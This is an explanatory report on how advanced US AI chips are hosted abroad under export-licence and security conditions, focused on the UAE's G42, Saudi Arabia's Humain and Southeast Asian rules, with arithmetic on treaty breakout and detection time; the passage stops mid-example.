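# Hosting AI chips in third countries under security conditions

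## What does it mean to host AI chips under security conditions, and what is breakout time?

Hosting AI chips under security conditions means that a state whose export law controls advanced AI chips lets firms install them in another country. In return, the firms, and sometimes the receiving government, accept limits on who may own, use and inspect the chips. The state that controls the chips, called the supplier, is the United States in almost every present case. The receiving state, called the host, may be the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or one of several others. Terms differ considerably between hosts. For example, the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) has let Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence since July 2026.

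Deals to host AI chips are trade and foreign policy deals, but they also matter for arms control. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, where the chips are and who can access them will help determine each party's breakout time, which is how quickly it could abandon the agreement and build what the agreement forbids.

### Chips, megawatts and operations

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Developers use AI chips for training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known examples, including the H100 and the newer GB300. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*,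 give this as one reason to build AI agreements around hardware. Another is that chips are physical objects, which inspectors can track more easily than data or algorithms.

An AI data centre houses thousands of these chips in racks, with fast links between them, a large power supply and cooling. In their summary of Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The estimate is uncertain because smuggled chips are hard to count.

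The simplest measure of a site is the number of chips in it, though a chip of the latest generation does several times the work of an older one. Another measure is the power the site can draw, in megawatts, which limits how many chips it can run at once. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can run 50,000 of them. Power capacity is useful to know because a grid connection is hard to hide and slow to change, while the owner may replace the chips every few years.

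Neither number measures how much computation went into building a particular model. Researchers measure that in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A training run might use 10^24 FLOP in total, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second.

Proposed treaties tend to limit total training FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft uses FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer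 to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training.

### Who controls a hosted chip

A company that keeps AI chips in its own building in its home country usually owns, guards, runs and uses them. Hosting splits these powers between parties, and the safety of a site depends on which party holds each one.

Ownership is legal title to the chips. The owner may sell them, lease them or pledge them against a loan. Physical custody belongs to whoever guards the building and can unplug a server and carry it out. A foreign company may employ the guards, but the host country controls the police and the army, so custody can change in a day regardless of what the contracts say. Diversion means moving chips to a place or an owner that the conditions forbid.

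Day-to-day operation is another kind of control. It belongs to the operator, the company that runs the data centre, which holds the administrator accounts, decides which jobs run on which machines and installs updates. A government that seized the building without the operator's cooperation would have the chips but not necessarily a working cluster. Tenants, the customers who rent computing time, use the chips over the network and may never set foot in the country. A tenant can train a model on another continent and download the result without moving any chips.

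The supplier state can also use its export law to cut off supplies to the operator. The operator depends on the chip maker for replacements when chips fail, for new generations of chips and for the software that keeps a cluster running well. A cut-off takes effect slowly, however, because the cluster keeps working with the chips that still function.

According to Harack and colleagues, governments could already verify agreements to share AI chips with another state. The one political limit is that the supplying state must find the remaining risk of misuse tolerable. It sets security conditions to try to reduce that risk to a level it will accept.

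### The export licence

The main legal tool for setting such conditions is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a stated purpose. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations.

US law covers chips abroad in two ways. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items of US origin remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, so this provision alone would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing also covers a chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it was made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. The rule applies to chips bound for any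 country. US jurisdiction therefore continues after the first sale, and an owner may also need US permission to send the chip to a third country or transfer it to another firm in the same country.

An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. The regulations require a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, but BIS explained in the Federal Register that it enforces this requirement only for destinations on certain country lists, for most recipients in the United Arab Emirates, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, wherever those companies operate.

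A licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application. BIS approves hardware up to a stated quantity and dollar value, generally for four years. The licence holder must tell the parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the licence requires it, collect written acknowledgements. If the ownership of a company on the licence changes, a new application is required. A licence obtained through a false statement is void from the day it was issued, and BIS may revoke any licence without notice.

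These powers are strong over permissions and future shipments but weaker over chips that have already arrived. After a permission is revoked, the chips stay in place and keep computing unless someone with custody or operational control intervenes. The regulations also use categories from the trade in goods (purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee and end-user). A tenant who only logs in from elsewhere does not fit neatly into any of them, so a supplier worried about remote access has to write conditions for it.

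The policy behind the licences can also change quickly, without a new statute. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China with case-by-case review under conditions.

### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a party would take, after deciding to break or leave an agreement, to gain the AI capability that the agreement was meant to withhold. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" more narrowly, to mean an attempt to create superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) before anyone can stop it. The broader sense is more useful for hosting, because an agreement might set its limit well below superintelligence.

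A simple estimate adds three stretches of time:

Breakout time = time to gain control + time to assemble staff, software and data + C / (N × p × u)

C is the number of operations needed to train the forbidden model, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. The fraction gives the length of the training run in seconds.

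Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which implies that each chip delivers roughly 10^15 useful operations a second (p × u in the fraction). At that rate, the same 16 chips would take almost two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, while 1,600 chips would take about a week. With a large data centre, the training run may therefore be the shortest part of a breakout. The rest of the time goes to getting hold of the machines and finding people who can use them.

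The formula assumes that the chips are already in a finished building with power, as they would be for a host with a working site on its territory. A party without such a building has to add construction time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre would take 12 months, and that the fastest completed build of any frontier facility took about four months.

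The estimate can be too high or too low. A party may recruit staff while it is still taking control of the site, which makes the true time shorter than the sum. Failed training runs make it longer. The most serious weakness is that C falls as algorithms improve. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this problem with Plan A, under which companies could keep researching algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once and gain a large advantage without any extra chips. Any breakout time based on today's value of C is therefore closer to an upper estimate.

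Detection time is the time between the start of a violation and the other parties learning of it, and it depends heavily on the kind of violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count chips and install cameras, and chips whose response time to a signal gives evidence of their location. Both methods can reveal that chips have left a building. A forbidden training run on chips that never move is harder to catch. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but think that five years of serious work would make it possible.

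Knowing of a violation stops nothing by itself. The other parties also need response time, to decide and then to act, whether by disabling the chips, cutting supply or restarting their own programmes. An agreement gives protection only if

breakout time > detection time + response time

and the difference between the two sides is the margin. Suppose a breakout takes nine months, detection two and a response four. The response is complete after six months, and the margin is three.

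That margin can disappear, because breakout time is counted from the decision to break out and detection time from the first violation. A careful defector will do the lawful work first, such as hiring engineers and collecting data. If that takes the first three of its nine months, the violation is detected in month five and the response is complete in month nine, leaving no margin.

Detection time is also an average. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival powers in which evidence of cheating turns up at random. If finding evidence takes two months on average, there is about an 8 percent chance that none turns up in the first five months, after which a four-month response would come too late. Gan adds that a state may comply even when it would probably get away with cheating. In the paper's main example, monitoring just strong enough to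 make a secret advance unprofitable catches it in time in only about 32 percent of cases. Being able to stop a breakout therefore requires much more monitoring than deterring one.

The margin also shrinks over time. Gan calculates how many months a lagging country would need, if it secretly resumed work, to reach the level at which the leader had paused. Because both sides keep adding chips during the pause, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If detection and response take six months, the agreement would protect the leader at the start and after one year, but not after two. The inputs are illustrative and come from a scenario, but the time would shrink under any agreement that caps training and lets the stock of chips grow.

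No AI treaty of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist. The breakout time for hosted chips is therefore how long a host would take to reach a hypothetical limit, such as 10^24 FLOP. A host that seized a data centre today would break contracts and licence conditions, but it would not break any international agreement on AI development.

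A given set of chips does not have a single breakout time either. In Gan's example, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up with its own computing power and 4.4 months with the leader's. The breakout times of host and supplier may differ by at least as much. A host has to take control of machines that others run, find specialists, and work with only the chips on its soil. The United States has experienced developers, their software and large numbers of chips at home, and the chips it has placed abroad add to its N only as long as its companies can access them.

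## What has the United States agreed with the United Arab Emirates?

The terms on which the United Arab Emirates hosts American AI chips come from four sources rather than a single treaty: a company investment in 2024, a framework that the two governments announced in May 2025, a series of export licences and the BIS rule of July 2026. The terms have loosened over time. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company G42 had to give up Chinese equipment to win an American partner. Since July 2026 it has been allowed to receive Nvidia's best chips without a licence, at least until April 2027.

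### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 builds AI services and data centres, and its division Core42 sells cloud computing. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the company has very close ties to the host government.

American officials worried about G42's links with China. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, and its investment fund had held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42. The company denied any connection with the Chinese government or military. It sold its Chinese holdings and said it was removing Chinese hardware.

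Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement that gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. The New York Times reported that the terms included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London.

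That remedy suits a commercial dispute, because it gives G42 a reason to keep its promises as long as it wants Microsoft's business. But a fine that an arbitrator imposes months later would do little to stop a government that had decided to take over a data centre.

### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the White House, the United States promised to make it easier for the Emirates to obtain advanced chips, and the Emirates promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones and guard against diversion. The Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

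Reuters, citing people familiar with a draft agreement, reported that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, which is the best-known figure. G42 would receive 20 percent, or 100,000, and American companies building data centres in the country would receive the rest. The binding terms may differ from the draft. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-control lawyer in Washington, told the business news outlet EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know all the parts of the US–Emirati agreements or how they connect.

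On the same trip, the governments unveiled a site for the chips, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), no AI campus outside the United States will be bigger when the builders finish it. G42 is working with American partners to develop Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster at the centre of the campus. According to OpenAI's announcement, G42 will build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, with a first phase of 200 megawatts due in 2026.

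At the rough figure of 2 kilowatts per chip used earlier, one year's imports at the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips would draw 1 gigawatt. That would fill Stargate UAE, and five years' imports would fill the campus. G42's share of each year's imports would draw about 200 megawatts.

How the chips are split between G42 and the American companies matters at least as much for breakout time as the total number of chips. If the Emirati government wanted Microsoft's chips, it would have to take them from a foreign owner and run them without Microsoft's staff, whereas G42's chips would already belong to a company controlled by the government's own security adviser.

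### The first licences

American companies still needed Commerce Department licences for any exports under the framework, a process that could take months and often ran late, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

Microsoft received some of the first licences. In November 2025 Smith wrote that licences from the Biden administration had let the company bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, into the Emirates. New licences issued in September 2025 covered GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. One GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, so the number of physical chips is much smaller. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the country, but none for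 G42.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, received a parallel authorisation. Both approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements. The 35,000 chips were about a third of G42's yearly share in the reported draft. They would draw roughly 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

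### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country's group determines which exceptions to the licensing rules an exporter may use. Until July 2026 the Emirates were in group D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and group D:4, for those that raise concerns about missile technology. On 10 July BIS removed them from both and added them to group A:5, which contains the United States' closest partners in export control.

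That change alone would have ended enforcement of the licence requirement for advanced chips, because BIS does not enforce it for countries in A:5. The rule therefore keeps the requirement for the Emirates but exempts three classes of recipient. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user belong to one of these classes.

| Exempt recipients | What they may receive | Expiry |
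|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Advanced chips without a licence, and other controlled goods under a broad exception | None stated |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Advanced chips without a licence | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Advanced chips without a licence, and other controlled goods under the same broad exception | None stated |

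The broad exception, License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, covers some military items, satellites and industrial technology. BIS expects the American companies to use it for goods such as thermal cameras to protect data centres. Egan, Leiter and colleagues point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that G42 and Core42 do not qualify for it.

Government agencies are the most surprising class given the risk of breakout, in which the host takes control of the chips. The exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, but the armed forces may buy chips outright, guard them and run them. The host would need almost no time to take control of those chips.

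The Federal Register entries for the approved companies contain no limit on quantity. If the ceiling of 500,000 chips a year still exists, it must be in the framework or another agreement. The change also deprives BIS of information, because a licence-free purchase gives it no count of the chips before they ship.

Other companies in the Emirates can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, a written ruling from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review licence applications, have no named role. A successful applicant could gain lasting access to chips after a shorter review than many single licences have needed. BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications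 for exports to MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

### The controls that remain

Being on the list does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular uses and users. The law firm Covington explains that an exporter still needs a licence to send chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The exporter also needs one if it knows that the chips will train AI models for such a company and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

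These limits left a gap around remote access. Suppose G42 lawfully received 10,000 chips and then rented them to a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model. The exporter might not have known about that company when it sold the chips. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics' main fear was that Beijing could end up renting the computing power.

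The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed the gap four months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or roughly 760 H100s.

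The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre later begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already did so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

The legal position before November is disputed. BIS says its older rules already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that read the rules more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. An operator in the Emirates could therefore have rented chips to a Chinese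 customer in good faith and still face an enforcement inquiry.

The November rule also gave the licence requirement for the Emirates a firmer legal basis. In July, as Covington noted, BIS kept that requirement by relying on a worldwide one from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had promised not to enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and created a separate requirement for the Emirates, again with an exception for preapproved companies.

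### What would it mean for G42 to become American?

In the explanatory preamble to the July rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval to keep their status if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

BIS did not define the phrase. On the least demanding reading, G42 would incorporate in an American state, which would take some paperwork and change little about who runs the company. On a more demanding reading, American investors would buy a majority of its shares. EnterpriseAM also raises an intermediate option, in which G42 would place its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board.

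Unlike the preamble, the binding text of the regulation does not mention either company becoming American. Under it, the authorisation for both companies expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The clause therefore mainly sets a deadline for Washington to decide again. Even if G42 had become American, it would still need BIS to extend its entry or move it to the list of American companies before that date. If it stayed Emirati, it could still apply through the 30-day procedure.

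EnterpriseAM suggests several reasons Washington might want such a date. The date would give the administration a way out if AI technology leaks to China, and something to trade in wider economic talks. The administration may also want an American stake in the company. It has already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special rights over that company's decisions.

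Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed in July. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest to an American company. In November G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had American shareholders and entities and would comply with all requirements, but it did not say whether it would become a US company.

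Conversion would hurt G42's sales of "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa. G42 promises these governments the legal and political control they would have over their own machines, but American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever it keeps the data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this sales pitch. The Emirates also have some bargaining power. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, both investors in G42, have influence in Washington, and Emirati money supports Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

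American ownership would change only part of the breakout problem. US courts and regulators would have more power over G42's directors, contracts and records, and American managers might refuse to join a forbidden training run. But the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, protected by Emirati police and soldiers.

A lapse would affect only chips not yet delivered, so the threat weakens with each delivery, and the deadline gives G42 a reason to take as many chips as it can before April.

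### Announced, licensed, delivered and switched on

Reports on the Emirati projects often don't distinguish between chips that have been promised, approved or put into operation. An estimate of breakout time should count in full only the chips that have arrived, and treat as immediately usable only those with power and networking.

| Stage | Microsoft | G42 and Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Expansion of its existing data centres | 5-gigawatt campus; 1-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
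| Licensed | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s by late 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 |
| Delivered | Equivalent of at least 21,500 A100s, by the company's account | No confirmed total |
| Switched on | Chips in use for cloud customers, by the company's account | No confirmed total |

Microsoft's figures are the firmest, though they come from the company itself. The evidence on Stargate UAE is much weaker. In November 2026, Hancock still described Nvidia's supply of GB300s to the cluster in the future tense. Some of the chips may have arrived by then, but the evidence doesn't justify counting a gigawatt of Emirati computing as existing capacity, or the 35,000 chips authorised in 2025 as delivered.

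Politics could slow what remains. Hancock reports that upheaval at Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026 gave American lawmakers new arguments for stricter chip laws. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and would probably survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but announce fewer new ones. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes that the Senate's annual defence bill includes versions of three chip-control proposals, one of which would make BIS require location tracking in exported chips.

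### Why Washington agreed

BIS gave defence and commerce as its reasons. The United States named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS credited them with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, part of the American war against Iran. BIS also cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and said the Emirates were America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. On security, it pointed to the Emirates' export-control system and the American export control officer stationed there.

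The war with Iran seems to have mattered most for the timing. Emirati officials had sought chips since the Biden administration. They lobbied against the war before joining the fighting when Iranian drones hit their country. According to the Wall Street Journal, Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better export status, citing India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the newspaper that fighting alongside the United States had shown the Emirates to be a reliable ally.

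*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) objects that the United States relaxed its controls significantly and that its gains are unclear. The text of the rule gives this some support, since nearly everything that BIS listed in the Emirates' favour had already happened and the rule places no new duty on the Emirati government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the rule before Congress as one of the administration's most significant achievements.

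Others object that military loyalty is the wrong test. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told the Wall Street Journal that being a great partner in the war does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. The Commerce Department replied by citing the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also rejected much of the criticism as inaccurate. The company argued that the new status would improve security. Sobolik's argument is stronger, because an ally may be sincere and still miss a shell company among its customers, so the value of its commitment depends on the checks behind it.

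### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

The sharpest dispute concerns Tahnoon's investment in a Trump family business. Tahnoon led the Emirati campaign for chips and controls the company that gained most from the rule. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, he and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. In financial disclosures published in June 2026, the president reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake.

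Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said at a House hearing in July 2026 that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler answered that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The public evidence does not show that the investment bought the rule. Emirati lobbying began before the stake existed, and support in the war could also explain the decision. But Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and Emirati officials took their case directly to the White House. A conflict of interest also exists when an official has a private reason to favour one side, even without proof of a bargain, and a payment of $263 million is a substantial reason.

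The conflict also affects how well the arrangement would hold. Washington can restrain G42 only if G42 believes Washington would cut off its access to chips after a breach. If Emirati leaders think business ties with the president's family protect them, they will take that threat less seriously. If they think their access depends on this president personally, they may instead hurry to secure chips before he leaves office.

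## How do Saudi Arabia and other host countries differ?

On 19 November 2025 the United States authorised as many chips for Humain, a Saudi company, as for G42. By December 2026 G42 no longer needed a licence to buy chips, but Humain still did. In Malaysia and Singapore, most buyers needed no licence until November 2026. One of the largest buyers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, is under US criminal investigation over possible breaches of export controls.

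### Humain and its planned sites

Humain launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models in Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set it up and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. EnterpriseAM's *Offset growth* reported that the state oil company, Aramco, had completed its purchase of a 49 percent stake by early November 2026. The Saudi state therefore has even more direct control over Humain than the Emirati government has over G42, and it would not need to seize chips that Humain already owned.

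Saudi Arabia has announced several projects, which would have different operators. Humain would own and run the "AI factories" it is planning with Nvidia. These would start with 18,000 GB300 chips and grow into a 500-megawatt cluster, and Saudi officials describe them as a sovereign asset for training national models. Amazon and Humain plan to invest more than $5 billion in a separate "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the cloud service on its own servers. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a third project, a 500-megawatt data centre that his company xAI would develop with Humain.

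Breakout would be easiest at the AI factories, because Humain's own staff would hold the administrator accounts. It would be harder at the AI Zone, because the government would have to run Amazon's machines without Amazon's help.

The Commerce Department attached "security and reporting requirements" to the November 2025 authorisation but gave few details, and BIS does not publish individual licences. A month earlier, Chavez listed the terms that observers expected, including a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, logs in a form that US officials approve, audits, and a right for US officials to inspect. Those terms would be fairly strict, but there is no public confirmation that the final licence contains them.

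Chavez also found no public agreement between Amazon and Humain like the one between Microsoft and G42, and no framework between the US and Saudi governments. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI the following month.

### From 600,000 chips to 27,000

Humain has announced plans for far more chips than Washington has approved. On the day of the authorisation, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. A few months later it expected to need 400,000 over four years, Semafor reported. The 35,000 authorised chips are about 6 percent of the higher figure and 9 percent of the lower one.

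In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller, more concrete plan. Hancock reports that they intend to install around 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed US customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

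If the 27,000 chips fill the whole 84 megawatts, each uses about 3.1 kilowatts, about 50% more than the rough figure of 2 kilowatts used earlier. The developers may be planning for chips that use more power, or leaving some capacity spare. If the chips are divided in proportion to power, about 16,000 would serve the American customer and 11,000 would serve everyone else.

Even with an American customer, Saudi Arabia will have ownership, custody and day-to-day operation of all 27,000 chips if the customer only rents time on machines that Humain owns and runs. If the customer instead runs its part of the cluster with its own staff, the Saudi government would find that part much harder to take over.

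The clearest evidence of working hardware involves chips from another American company, AMD. In August 2026, AMD, Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco said that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). There is no confirmed total for AMD or Nvidia chips, so an estimate of Saudi breakout time should not count the 35,000 as installed.

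### Does Saudi Arabia still need licences?

Saudi Arabia still needs licences, although BIS now reviews applications with a presumption of approval. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS extended its advanced-chip controls to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and others in October 2023 because Chinese entities had used third countries to obtain restricted items.

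The November 2026 rule kept the license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners in group A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the missile technology group. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that the presumption of approval covers exports to D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS will therefore normally approve an application unless it finds a reason to refuse, but an exporter must still apply and wait.

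The licence requirement seems to apply to American companies in Saudi Arabia too. BIS exempts American-owned data centres in Malaysia and four other countries from a similar requirement, and it exempts named American companies in the Emirates. The rule has no equivalent exemption for D:4 countries. Amazon could therefore send chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence but would need one for its site in Saudi Arabia.

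Businesses and analysts disagree about how secure Saudi access to chips is. Amit Jain, chief executive of the video AI company Luma AI, told Semafor after the 2025 approval that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone". Luma planned to start using Saudi computing within weeks. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026), political economist June Park said that BIS can revoke the Saudi licence for a specific product or user, and that the licence "may be ephemeral". Park's assessment is better supported, because a licence for a fixed quantity gives no right to buy more, and the kingdom's plans depend on hundreds of thousands of chips it has no approval to buy.

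Park offers several reasons why the Emirates got better terms. Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally of the United States, not a Major Defense Partner like the Emirates, and Park does not know whether Humain has a similar arrangement to the Emirates' with a resident BIS officer. The Emirates also agreed to their framework six months before the Saudi memorandum, though Park gives little weight to timing.

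Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not clearly differ in their links with China. The Chinese company Huawei has offered cloud services in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

Humain has since formed another link with a Chinese company. In September 2026 it announced humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Paying a Chinese company for a model is different from giving it chips, but if MiniMax rented enough computing power in a Saudi data centre to pass the threshold in the November rule, the operator would need a licence.

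### Why the rules differ between countries

BIS built its advanced-chip controls on older country lists. The October 2023 rules covered 24 countries in groups D:1 and D:4 and 22 countries under US arms embargoes in group D:5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). Saudi Arabia was on one of these lists because of missile proliferation. Malaysia and Singapore were on none, so a company based there could buy advanced chips without a licence even if it did a lot of business with China.

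India has faced lighter restrictions throughout. It has been in group A:5 since 2018, so an Indian company without a Chinese parent can still buy advanced chips without a licence. The exporter has to apply for one only if the data centre will provide large-scale computing to Chinese-owned companies.

The rules also depend on who owns the buyer. The worldwide licence requirement for companies with a parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country dates from November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved it into a worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the new system, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had also lapsed. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end chips.

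On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the ownership requirement had remained in force throughout. However, genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing their existing hardware until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

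The gap for local companies in Southeast Asia lasted until 19 November 2026, when BIS required licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Department had drafted controls on Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. Buyers therefore had 16 months' warning. Just before the rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres, Reuters reported.

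Suppose four companies had each wanted to install 10,000 GB300s in Malaysia:

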